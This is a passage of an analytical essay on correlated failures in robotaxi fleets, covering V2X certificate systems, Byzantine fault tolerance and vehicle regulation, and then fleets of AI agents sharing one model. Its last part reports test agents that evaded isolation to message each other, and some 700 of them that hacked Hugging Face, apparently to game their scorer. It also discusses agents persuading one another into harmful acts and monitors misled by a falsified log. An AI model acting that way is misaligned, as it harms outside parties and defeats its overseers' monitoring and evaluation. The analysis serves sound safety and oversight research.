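Whether a second approval is worth a 2.5-minute delay depends on the emergency. If the fleet has four real emergencies a year, and a manager acting alone would wrongly stop it once in ten years, then over ten years the rule delays the response to 40 emergencies by a total of 100 minutes. It also prevents one wrongful stop, if the second manager catches the mistake. The delay would hardly have mattered in the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the requests surged, but it would matter a great deal if cars were driving into floodwater.

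One compromise is to let a single manager order a stop that lapses after 15 minutes unless a second manager confirms it. A manager can then respond quickly to a real emergency, and someone using a stolen account can stop the fleet only briefly, provided they can't repeat the order.

Extra approvers also help less if they all rely on the same information. In the blackout, a city official with the same optimistic PG&E forecast as Waymo's staff might well have kept the service running too. An approver with a separate source, such as reports from firefighters on the street, would be more useful than two more people looking at the operator's dashboard.

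### Cars that report one another

Machines can do some of the checking themselves. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes cars that broadcast a short radio message up to ten times a second. Each message gives the time and the car's position, speed and recent path, so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a likely collision. The message also carries a digital signature, and receivers ignore it if the signature fails the check.

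A valid signature shows that an enrolled car sent the message, but not that the message is true. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) points out that a hacked car with valid credentials can broadcast a false position or a made-up hazard and pass every cryptographic check.

The receiving cars therefore have to judge whether the content is plausible. Suppose a car reports its position as three metres to the left of its real one, in the oncoming lane. Oncoming cars get collision warnings about a car that isn't there. They store the suspicious messages and send them to a central body, the misbehaviour authority. One report proves little, but reports from many cars lead the authority to investigate. It may then withdraw the sender's certificates, the digital documents used to verify its signatures. Other cars will then ignore its messages, but the car itself can carry on driving.

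The system's designers assumed that the messages would only warn human drivers and never control a car, so their risk assessment found no direct danger to life from a hack of the credential system. That assumption wouldn't hold for a robotaxi that braked because of a radio message.

### How the US system splits knowledge

The Security Credential Management System (SCMS) issues and withdraws these certificates. A car that signed ten position reports a second under one permanent identity would be very easy to follow, so each car gets at least 20 certificates a week and switches among them, perhaps every five minutes. A fleet of 300 million vehicles would need about 300 billion certificates a year. The largest comparable system that Brecht and colleagues knew of, which serves bank cards, issued fewer than 10 billion.

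Frequent switching protects drivers from eavesdroppers but not from the office that issues the certificates. The SCMS therefore divides the work among several offices, which separate organisations are supposed to run:

1. An enrolment authority gives a new car a long-term certificate, which the car uses to request others.
2. The car sends one request to a registration authority, which checks that the car is entitled to certificates. The request goes through a proxy that hides the car's network address, and with it the car's location.
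3. The registration authority expands this into a separate request for each certificate and shuffles them with requests from other cars, for example 10,000 at a time.
4. Two linkage authorities each supply one encrypted half of a serial number for every certificate.
5. A pseudonym authority combines the halves, signs the certificate and encrypts it so that only the car can read it.
6. The registration authority bundles the encrypted certificates into weekly batches for the car to download.

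The registration authority therefore knows which car requested the certificates but can't read them. The pseudonym authority can read them but doesn't know which car they belong to, and each linkage authority has only its own half of each serial number. At least two of these authorities would have to collude to track a car.

Step 3 relies on some neat algebra, which lets one request produce thousands of unrelated-looking keys. The car picks a secret number a and publishes A = aG, where G is an agreed point on an elliptic curve. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from A to a. The car also sends a function f, and for certificate number i the registration authority computes the public key

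B = A + f(i)G

Only the car can compute the matching secret, a + f(i), because only the car knows a. The pseudonym authority then picks a random number c and uses B + cG as the final public key. It encrypts c for the car, whose secret becomes a + f(i) + c. The registration authority knows every B but not c, so it can't recognise the keys once they are in use.

### Removing a car from the system

The same separation applies when the misbehaviour authority investigates. If it suspects that two certificates belong to one car, it can't check this alone. It has to get the encrypted serial-number halves from the pseudonym authority and then ask a linkage authority whether they match. The linkage authority can answer only yes or no.

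The pseudonym authority, the registration authority and both linkage authorities must cooperate to withdraw a car's certificates. The registration authority stops issuing new certificates to the car, without revealing the car's enrolment certificate. Each linkage authority hands over a number called a seed, and the misbehaviour authority publishes both seeds in a revocation list. Other cars use the seeds to calculate the current and future serial numbers and recognise the excluded car's messages. Because each week's seed is a hash of the previous week's, nobody can run the calculation backwards to find out where the car had been.

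*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* calls this arrangement "checks and balances". It strongly recommends that the offices ask the misbehaviour authority for proof of authorisation, limit the information they give it, and record all its requests so that auditors can review them.

Even so, the system can exclude honest cars, for example if several hacked cars file false reports about the same victim. Since each car has 20 certificates valid at once, a single hacked car might pose as 20 witnesses, unless the authority also checks whether the reports come from the same car. Ordinary errors could matter more than false reports. If the system wrongly excluded 1 honest car in 100,000 each year, 3,000 of the 300 million cars would lose their certificates. If it also caught 1,000 misbehaving cars, three-quarters of the excluded cars would be honest.

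Those owners would have no quick remedy, because a revocation could not be undone when the paper appeared. A car could return only by repeating the whole enrolment process, which the paper compares to a factory reset. Requiring more reports before excluding a car would protect honest owners but also give a real attacker more time.

One possible attack that Brecht and colleagues list is taking over the revocation process to exclude cars in bulk. The design limits this by allowing separate revocation lists for different groups of vehicles, so someone who takes over the office that signs one list can't use it to exclude cars that belong to another.

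Revocation is also limited by the size of the list each car can store, which the designers assumed would be at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kilobytes. All of Waymo's 4,000 cars would fit. Listing the 1.4 million vehicles that Fiat Chrysler recalled after the Jeep hack would take about 56 megabytes, so cars with little memory would have to ignore most of the list. Revocation therefore works much better for a few faulty cars than for a flaw shared by a whole model line.

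### Electors and the root authority

Every certificate check ends at a root authority, whose own certificate the cars trust from the start. If a thief stole the root's secret key, cars could no longer trust any certificate that depends on it. In most systems of this kind, every car would then have to go to a workshop for a new root certificate.

The SCMS avoids this with electors, separate key holders that stay offline and outside the normal hierarchy. Cars receive the electors' certificates when they enrol. If a majority of electors signs a ballot, the cars accept a new root or stop trusting the old one. A majority can also add or remove electors this way.

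With 2n + 1 electors, the system can lose n of them, so three electors allow for one loss and five allow for two. A thief with n keys is one short of a majority, and the remaining n + 1 electors have just enough votes to replace both the root and the lost electors. Each elector can also use a different kind of cryptography, so that a mathematical breakthrough against one method doesn't compromise them all.

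Removing a root still cuts off the cars that depended on it until they have enrolled again and received new certificates. Power isn't fully divided, either, because the system has only one misbehaviour authority, one office that writes its policy files and one SCMS Manager. According to requirements published by the U.S. Department of Transportation, the SCMS Manager handles replacing a compromised root and gets several electors to sign the new certificate. An absent or captured manager could at least delay the replacement.

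### How far it is deployed

The U.S. Department of Transportation proposed in January 2017 to require these radios in new cars, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. An early version of the SCMS had run in a large road trial, and in 2018 Brecht and colleagues wrote that the design was moving from research to a proof of concept and would then be used in the department's pilot projects. A later diagram in the department's training slides, taken from the engineering standard IEEE P1609.2.1, still has several electors and two linkage authorities.

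Commercial providers now run such systems, but neither the United States nor Canada has a common certificate policy, according to *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a report by the industry association 5GAA. A few providers have written their own policies, but 5GAA calls these incomplete and says the situation is hindering adoption. The lack of a common policy also makes the privacy promise hard to check, because the promise depends on separate organisations running the offices, and a diagram doesn't show who runs them.

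### How many faulty machines a group can tolerate

A car can check a ballot by counting the signatures on it. Agreement is harder when machines exchange unsigned messages and a faulty one may send different messages to different neighbours. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), worked out how many faulty machines such a group can tolerate. They described the problem as a puzzle about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger.

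In a fleet of three cars, A, B and C, A decides whether they all stop or go on. If B receives "stop" from A, but C reports that A sent "go on", then either C is misreporting or A sent two different orders, and B can't tell which. B has to obey A if A is working correctly, and since B can't rule that out, it must always follow the order it received directly from A. The same applies to C. A faulty A can therefore send "stop" to B and "go on" to C, and B will stop while C goes on.

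A fourth car, D, solves the problem. B, C and D send one another the value they received from A, and each follows the majority of the three values. If one of them is faulty, the other two each still have two correct values, which form the majority. If A is faulty, B, C and D all report accurately, so they compare the same three values and reach the same result.

In general, without signed messages, n machines can agree despite f faulty ones only if

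n ≥ 3f + 1

To see why, suppose a method worked for 3f machines with f of them faulty. Three cars could then each simulate f machines, and one faulty car would corrupt only the f machines it simulates. The method would therefore also work for three cars with one faulty, which is impossible. A fleet of 100 machines can therefore tolerate at most 33 faulty ones.

Signed messages remove this limit, because two different orders signed by the same leader prove that it is faulty. The honest machines can then agree no matter how many others are faulty. But a majority vote on what to do still needs an honest majority, which is why the SCMS needs 2n + 1 electors to survive the loss of n.

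Agreement also takes time. To tolerate f faulty machines, a message may have to pass through f + 1 steps, and Lamport and colleagues cite a proof that no method can avoid this. With 33 faulty machines and ten steps a second, agreement could take 3.4 seconds, in which a car at 35 mph travels more than 50 metres. The number of messages the original method needs for such a group also has 66 digits, although later methods need far fewer. Cars could perhaps vote on whether to trust a map update, but voting would be too slow for deciding whether to brake.

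Broken connections also count toward the number of faults the group can tolerate, because other machines can't distinguish a silent car from a faulty one. If 20 cars out of 100 have no signal, the group can tolerate only 13 others that send false messages. The method guarantees that all the honest machines use the same input, but not that the input is correct. If the map server sends them a wrong road closure, they will agree on it.

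### One program in 100 machines

The figure of 33 doesn't measure how likely 34 machines are to go wrong together. If each of 100 machines had an independent 10% chance of being compromised by an attacker, the chance of losing 34 or more would be less than one in 10 billion. If all 100 run the same flawed program, one exploit can compromise them all, and that chance rises to 10%.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) assumes that machines fail independently. To make that true under attack, Castro and Liskov say each machine should have its own version of the software and operating system, its own administrator and its own administrator password. A robotaxi operator does nearly the opposite by having its cars share software and administrators.

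It therefore makes more sense to count a fleet's designs than its cars. If 100 cars are divided equally among four designs, a flaw in one design affects 25 cars, which is within the limit of 33. With three designs, at least one has 34 or more cars, and a flaw in that design is enough to prevent agreement. A fleet needs seven designs to survive flaws in two at once. Few cities will ever have seven robotaxi companies, and no company is likely to build four driving systems.

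It is much cheaper to diversify only the few programs and people that approve a fleet-wide stop. Their accounts also have to be separate. If a city official and two managers all sign in through the operator's login service, an intruder who controls that service can approve a stop in all three names. The official should therefore approve stops through a system the operator doesn't run, using a signing key the operator has never held.

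## Regulators and outside inspectors

City officials can have direct control over a fleet only if a law or permit grants it. Governments also have slower ways to check an operator, such as inspecting its cars before sale, restricting who supplies the parts, or stopping the company from growing after a failure. Vehicle rules traditionally deal with one car or one crash at a time, so it's unclear whether these powers help when hundreds of cars fail together.

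### The UN rules on cybersecurity and updates

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations that countries can adopt. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cybersecurity and works in two stages. A maker must first show a national approval authority that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning procedures for finding and treating risks throughout the life of a vehicle type, from its design until the last vehicle leaves the road. The authority then issues a certificate, valid for up to three years, that lets the maker apply for approval of each vehicle type. For each application, the authority, or a testing body acting for it, checks the maker's documents and tests a sample vehicle.

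At least once a year, the maker must report new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. If the reports are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, and the maker may then lose its approvals too.

Approving a whole type at once suits a fleet, because a flaw in the sample car is probably in all the others. The regulation also covers servers and staff as well as cars. Several of the threats that makers must consider match known cases:

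| Threat on UNECE's list | What the maker must do | A similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets into the back end over the internet | Apply controls that minimise unauthorised access | Subaru's staff portal |
| An attack stops the back end from serving the cars | Have recovery measures for critical servers | Wuhan, if the cloud link failed, though nobody has called it an attack |
| Someone corrupts software before the update process starts | Use secure update procedures | SolarWinds |
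| Someone extracts secret keys | Control how keys are stored | The KARR anti-theft devices |

The required measures are loose, however. "Secure update procedures" could mean Uptane's two repositories or something much simpler. The regulation doesn't limit how many cars one account may command, and its recovery measures cover the server but not what the cars do while it is down. To help makers judge the severity of an attack, UNECE also lists possible effects, such as a loss of data or a vehicle function that stops working. The list doesn't include the number of cars affected, so a maker could give the same rating to a flaw that stops one car and a flaw that stops 4,000.

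According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. Neither the United States nor China has signed up to it, according to Resillion's *What is UN 155?*, so it doesn't cover Waymo's or Baidu's fleets in their home countries.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the regulation works, because the yearly reports go to the authority, which isn't required to publish them. Makers must deal with serious vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation doesn't define how long that is. Volkswagen took 18 months to start sending out the repair for its ID.4, and the text gives no way to tell whether that was reasonable. The sample tests focus on risks that the maker itself has rated as high, although the authority may test others. Kaspersky's specialists,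 who are security researchers themselves, credit security researchers more than anyone else with getting carmakers to invest in security. The break-ins at Subaru and Kia fit that view, since outsiders found the flaws and the makers then fixed them.

The inspectors do check one another. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must upload its methods to a shared database, where other countries' authorities have 14 days to comment. A UNECE working party settles any remaining disagreements. This review matters because an authority may recognise a management-system certificate issued in another country, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs. Recognition avoids repeated inspections, but one lenient authority could let the same weakness into several countries.

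The duties continue after production of a car model ends, but according to another GlobalAutoRegs entry, UNECE's working party received a request in 2026 for guidance on the legal basis for such duties and on which authority they concern. Cars with old weaknesses may stay on the road for another 15 or 20 years, so it matters who can still order a repair.

The companion rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), covers software updates. Here too, an authority must confirm that the maker has a suitable management system before approving a vehicle, as SecureWorld explains. Makers need records showing what software each vehicle type is running and whether a new update changes anything the approval covers, according to itemis' *UNECE R156*. After a bad update, these records would help the maker find the cars that need repair, but they wouldn't reduce the number that received it on the first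 day, which is the purpose of a staged release.

### The American ban on Chinese and Russian car technology

The US Commerce Department has banned certain car technology from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or can direct. The rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), covers their software for automated driving, and their software and hardware for connecting a car to the outside world. It took effect on 17 March 2025. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, and the Trump administration has kept both, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026).

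The security case is that a government that can give orders to a carmaker may not need to hack its cars. The Bureau argues that Chinese and Russian law can compel carmakers and their suppliers to cooperate with the intelligence services, which could give those services drivers' data or remote control of cars. It adds that China has already placed malware in American infrastructure networks. Most barriers against intruders would not prevent this kind of attack. A maker that holds all the signing keys can send a harmful update that passes every check, and no gateway or separate back end will stop a supplier from misusing access it is supposed to have.

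But a supplier's nationality has little to do with whether its software has bugs. The Jeep's head unit, Subaru's staff portal and the login servers with a factory-set password were all dangerous without any order from the Chinese or Russian government. Jacobs, in *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul*, reports that existing software may stay in use if a non-Chinese company took it over before 17 March 2026. An Ohio company, Eagle Wireless, acquired code from China's Quectel, the world's largest supplier of the modules that connect cars to the phone network. Because the new owner is outside the reach of Chinese law, the transfer deals with the Bureau's main worry about future updates, but it doesn't remove any flaws already in the code.

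The ban could make shared failures either more or less likely. If ten equal suppliers each served a tenth of new cars and two had to leave, a flaw at one of the remaining eight would reach 12.5% of cars instead of 10%. If the ban instead removed one dominant supplier and several small ones replaced it, each flaw would reach fewer cars.

The Bureau's draft rule would have made companies submit lists of their hardware and software components and of the outside addresses their hardware connects to. An inspector could have used these lists to see that two competing brands contained the same module. The final rule narrowed what companies must submit and required them to keep records instead. Complete lists would be difficult to compile in any case. Suppliers told Jacobs's sources that their source code is their own property, and the suppliers' association MEMA asked the department, "would the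 restrictions be applicable to a single line of code?"

Companies can apply for exceptions, but the department doesn't publish its decisions. Volvo Cars, which the Chinese company Geely controls, said in May 2026 that it had received an authorisation. Shaikh's *US Could Ban China-Linked Connected Cars as Bipartisan Push Gathers Steam* reports that the department refused one to Polestar, which Geely also controls. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether Volvo succeeded because it had better safeguards or because its lawyers made a better case.

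Congress may soon turn the ban into law. On 2 December 2026, the sponsors of the Connected Vehicle Security Act announced a deal with congressional leaders and wanted to pass the bill before Congress adjourned, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. Lawmakers Reach Deal on Bill to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). Business Today's *US lawmakers move to block Chinese automakers from roads until 2042* describes a ban on sales by carmakers with Chinese ownership of 20% or more, a threshold that falls to 15% in 2030. Mercedes-Benz, whose Chinese shareholders own just under 20%, can continue selling and supports the bill. These thresholds have more to do with trade and ownership than with software, since lowering the limit doesn't change how easy a car is to hack.

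### California's emergency rules

California has gone further than the UN or the Commerce Department in dealing with cars that stop in the road. In April 2026 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations, partly to carry out the state law AB 1777. The regulations' emergency provisions have applied since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

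Local emergency officials can now declare a zone that self-driving cars must leave or stay out of. The company must direct its cars out within two minutes of receiving the order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. During the San Francisco blackout, one city employee waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline. Even if nobody at the company can move the car, a firefighter who learns this quickly may use the override.

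The zone order still depends on the company it is meant to control, because it reaches the cars through the manufacturer. If the manufacturer's back end is down, or an intruder controls it, the order may never arrive. A zone that the city signed with its own key and broadcast directly to the cars would be more independent, but the city would then have to protect that key.

Police can also issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for a traffic violation, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Koopman told ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* that even a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company. He saw some validity in the argument that recording violations is enough, but he cares about what happens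 afterwards. The DMV can take stronger action by limiting where a company operates, at what speed, in what weather and with how many cars.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which shares responsibility for robotaxi permits with the DMV, said after the blackout that it was also looking into the incident. Much of what the public knows about that evening comes from Waymo's filing to the commission, including the figure of 829 cars in the affected area. The DMV's new rules also require companies to report immobilised cars, so the state shouldn't have to argue in a future blackout about whether the number of stops is a trade secret.

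### China's permit freeze

Chinese authorities suspended new driverless-car permits for the whole industry after more than 100 of Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and carried in The Straits Times as *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Three national agencies also called in officials from cities with robotaxis and asked local governments for a full self-review.

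Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan, but the regulators' freeze also affected its rivals Pony AI and WeRide, though both said their cars were running normally. Regulators had reason to include them. If the cars in Wuhan stopped because of how they reacted to a lost connection, other companies might have made the same design choice, and regulators couldn't know without checking their cars.

A city is less likely to lose all its robotaxis at once if several companies with different software serve it. Freezing every company's growth keeps the smaller companies small and preserves the dominant operator's share of the fleet. It also does nothing about the cars already on the road, which could still stop together. Regulators could have inspected how each company's cars respond to a lost connection and let each company grow again as soon as it passed.

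Permitting resumed gradually in some cities after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (The Straits Times, 2026), another Bloomberg report with unnamed sources. One of the first permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. By August, Baidu's customers could order cars again in parts of outer Wuhan, away from the busiest districts, the Chinese site FintecDaily reported. Neither Baidu nor the government had published a detailed cause. The review may have found it, but foreign regulators and competitors that weren't told can't check other cars for the same fault. The nuclear industry has a data exchange on common-cause failures to prevent this problem.

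### Extra conditions for large fleets

Koopman and Cummings told the Cyprus Mail that operators should have to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to make sure they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman said that, after the blackout, regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't demand some proof that Waymo could cope with an earthquake.

California's ordinary permit tests don't show how a company's remote staff would cope with 1,000 cars. They require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish either stage in 50 days. The company must also submit a safety case that covers its operations, and the DMV could use this to ask how they would work with a larger fleet.

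After the blackout, Waymo said it was refining its early confirmation checks to match its current scale. This supports Koopman and Cummings, because it means the fleet outgrew a safety procedure before anyone replaced it. But operators have a good argument against a strict cap. If robotaxis have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Waymo claims, keeping them off the road will cause some injuries. A fixed cap would also treat 1,000 cars in one city the same as 1,000 spread over ten, and a company could avoid it by splitting into two firms that share a back end.

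A condition based on capacity would avoid most of these problems. Suppose that in the worst plausible emergency a car drives for Z minutes between requests, and that each answer takes s minutes. A car then needs s minutes of a remote assistant's time in every Z + s minutes, so c assistants can keep up with at most

N = c × (Z + s) / s

cars. With 70 assistants and 30-second answers, the limit is 350 cars if each one needs help after every two minutes of driving, and 2,870 if it can drive for 20 minutes. The operator could then earn a larger fleet by making its cars less dependent on help. In practice the limit should be somewhat lower, since requests arrive unevenly and queues form before the staff are fully busy.

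### What inspectors get to see

An inspector needs all the numbers in the formula to apply such a rule. The SFCTA reports that at the hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars. The supervisors had little leverage because the state issues the permits, even though the city has to deal with the stopped cars.

To judge whether Waymo's agents could handle an emergency, an inspector would need to know how long answers take in an emergency and how often the cars ask for help, as well as how many agents are on duty. Waymo's worldwide figure is about 70 agents for 3,000 cars. If each answer took 30 seconds, the agents could keep up as long as each car drove for at least 21 minutes between requests. If each answer took two minutes, that would rise to 84 minutes. For the 829 cars in the blackout area alone, about five and a half minutes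 between requests would be enough with 30-second answers, provided that all 70 agents could drop their other work.

Companies have some reason to keep these details from competitors, but that doesn't justify keeping them from an inspector. Under UN Regulation 155, a maker can keep sensitive documents on its own premises if it lets the authority inspect them, and the authority must treat trade secrets as confidential. California could use the same arrangement for staffing and response times, and publish only whether the operator passed.

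Inspectors can also learn a lot without seeing operators' secrets. For example, they could require operators to run the drill that cuts off remote assistance to empty cars. If 50 cars take part and all of them reach the kerb, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would leave around 50 of the 829 cars in the blackout area stuck in the road. If 300 cars took part and all succeeded, that upper limit would fall to about 1%, or eight cars. The cars would have to start from many different streets, though, because 300 identical cars at the same kerb would mostly repeat one test.

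## Fleets of AI agents built on one model

A thousand AI agents can have the same weakness as 300 identical cars at one kerb. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Much as robotaxis share their driving software, many agents often run on the same foundation model, a large trained model that its maker offers to many customers.

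Before such agents were common, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano feared a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems go wrong together and people can't recover. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two routes to an AI catastrophe, one of which ends in sudden breakdowns of this kind. He doubted that a catastrophe would begin with one powerful, malicious system surprising its creators.

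Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (Cold Takes, 2022) suggested a remedy he called "AI checks and balances". AI systems would supervise and criticise one another, which might keep people safe even if no single system was safe. The remedy is weakest in the situation Christiano described, because overseers that fail together with the agents they watch can't correct them.

### A floor that more agents don't lower

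Nagaraj and Lee (2026) express the worry mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but their monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. They chose the numbers in it to illustrate the argument and didn't measure them in any real fleet.

In the basic model, each agent causes some harm through its own mishaps, which occur independently of other agents' mishaps. Occasionally a shared shock, such as a bad model update, also harms every agent's work at once. In the worked example, an agent's own mishaps cause an average of 0.15 units of harm per period. The shock occurs in 3% of periods and adds 1 unit per agent, so the average harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.18 units per period.

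Banks prepare for bad periods more than for average ones, so Nagaraj and Lee look at the average harm in the worst 5% of periods. In a very large fleet, the separate mishaps even out to about 0.15 per agent in every period, and only the shock makes one period worse than another. The worst 5% therefore include every period with a shock, which is three periods in every five, and the average harm in them is 0.15 + 3/5 × 1 = 0.75. In general,

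Floor = m + S p / t

where m is the average harm from an agent's own mishaps, S is the size of the shock, p is its probability, and t is the share of periods that count as the worst (t must be at least p).

With no shared shock, one agent would average 0.60 in its worst 5% of periods, 1,000 agents would average 0.16 each, and a still larger fleet would approach 0.15. With the shock, one agent averages 0.98, and no number of agents gets the figure below 0.75. (These figures use the same distribution of mishaps as the monograph's simulations.)

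The floor follows almost directly from the assumption that one shock hits every agent. The formula for 2,500 robotaxis has the same property, because correlation between cars makes the share of stopped cars vary by an amount that a bigger fleet can't average away. The formula for the floor gives its height for a given p, but p is very hard to estimate because, as Nagaraj and Lee concede, an operator may have seen only one fleet-wide event, or none, in its whole history.

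An operator can lower the floor by exposing fewer agents to each shock. If a new version of the model goes to half of the agents first, a fault in it causes half as much loss per agent, averaged across the fleet, and the floor falls from 0.75 to 0.45. Dividing the fleet permanently between two models, each with a separate 3% risk, lowers the floor to 0.66, and four such models lower it to 0.43. The gain from two models is small because the shocks, though smaller, come more often, as in a divided car fleet, and even this gain depends on the models failing separately.

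### Whether different models fail separately

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using language models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. One leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

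When two models both got a question wrong on the larger leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had fewer options, the figures were 60% and 33%. Sharing a maker raised agreement on the larger leaderboard by about 7 percentage points and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8, so most of the agreement remained between models that shared neither. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

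More accurate models also made more similar errors. This makes a second model less useful as a backup, because a company will usually choose another accurate one.

The comparison with random guessing probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and Knight and Leveson's students also made mistakes in the same places without copying one another. If the official answer to a question is wrong, all the accurate models will be marked wrong on it together. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time, which matters most for a backup.

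Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés for real job descriptions, then simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from the 20, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been weak candidates whom any careful reader would reject, so shared error may not explain the whole gap. But the firms' rankings were clearly not independent, even with 20 models to choose from.

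In the experiments with AI-written code, using different models also helped, but less than it would have if the models had failed independently. A second model is therefore worth having, but an operator shouldn't estimate how often both will fail by multiplying their failure rates together.

### Spread by persuasion

Agents can also compromise one another. Nagaraj and Lee find that, as with worms, an outbreak stays small if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. They also describe a way of spreading that worms don't have, in which a compromised agent can send another agent a message that makes a harmful request look authorised. The second agent then carries out the request with its own legitimate permissions, and no software flaw is needed.

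The model adds together the spread from two routes, technical access and persuasion. Suppose each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through shared passwords and tools. This is below the threshold of 1 for a large outbreak, so a security team that checked only the technical route would call the fleet safe. If each compromised agent also persuades an average of 0.4 others, the total is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet.

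Persuasion can also carry an outbreak across barriers between parts of a fleet. When the total is 2, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of an undivided fleet. Dividing the fleet into 16 isolated parts limits an outbreak that starts in one place to 5% of the fleet. But if the operator separates only the passwords and tools, agents in all 16 parts may still read the same message channel. If persuasion alone is above the threshold, the number of parts then no longer limits the outbreak.

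Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent persuaded by an argument also spreads the technical attack. If it can only pass on the argument, the larger number alone is compared with the threshold, and the fleet with 0.8 and 0.4 stays below it. Nagaraj and Lee think the first assumption fits agents that write to a shared workspace, but they have no measurements from real fleets.

They do cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which language models made trading decisions after seeing coloured signals. When the experimenters replaced the colours with good and bad news and stated the probabilities in full, about a quarter of the decisions became outright errors. Nobody was trying to deceive the models, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that presentation can outweigh content.

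Agents on different models could also fail together by imitating one another. Suppose each agent adds to its own harm a share d of the average harm that the others cause. The fleet's average A then satisfies A = 0.15 + dA, so

A = 0.15 / (1 − d)

At d = 0.1 the average is 0.17, and at d = 0.6 it is 0.375. If agents defer to one another more in a crisis, they all get worse together, even if they share no model. It isn't known whether they do defer more then, and Nagaraj and Lee say no experiment has yet tested language models under stress. In calm conditions, the language models in Hansen and Lee's experiment were less inclined to follow the crowd than human finance professionals. They followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals.

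### Acts that monitoring can't undo

A fleet manager who can't prevent every fault can sometimes catch gradual harm as it happens, if the monitor is fast enough. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading agent that starts to drift towards a limit and would cross it in 20 seconds. Their monitor needs about 35 checks to confirm that something is wrong. That takes 3.5 seconds if it checks every tenth of a second, which leaves time to step in, but more than 17 minutes if it checks every 30 seconds.

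Extra monitors help less if they all depend on the same evidence. When the errors of any two monitors have correlation r, averaging N of them leaves a share

r + (1 − r)/N

of one monitor's error variance. For r = 0.2, five monitors leave 36% and a hundred leave 21%. Five monitors that read the same activity log are close to r = 1, because one falsified log misleads all of them.

Irreversible acts are different. Suppose agents with permission to delete a company's main database do so by mistake at a rate of h times a year, and the deletion is instant. The chance that it happens within T years is

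P = 1 − e^(−hT)

For h = 0.02 and five years, the chance is about 10%. The formula doesn't include the number of monitors, so adding more doesn't change the result.

As Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge, this conclusion also follows directly from an assumption, namely that nothing a monitor does can change h. Oversight of irreversible acts can still help. A check that holds every deletion until a person approves it lowers h, and they count it as prevention. An operator can also make some acts reversible, for example by delaying deletions for 24 hours. Their argument applies to a monitor that learns of the act only after it has happened, and the remedy is to remove permission to perform the act from agents that don't need it.

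### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account of the incident. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

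OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and had meant to isolate them from one another. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a service they all used, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 then took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

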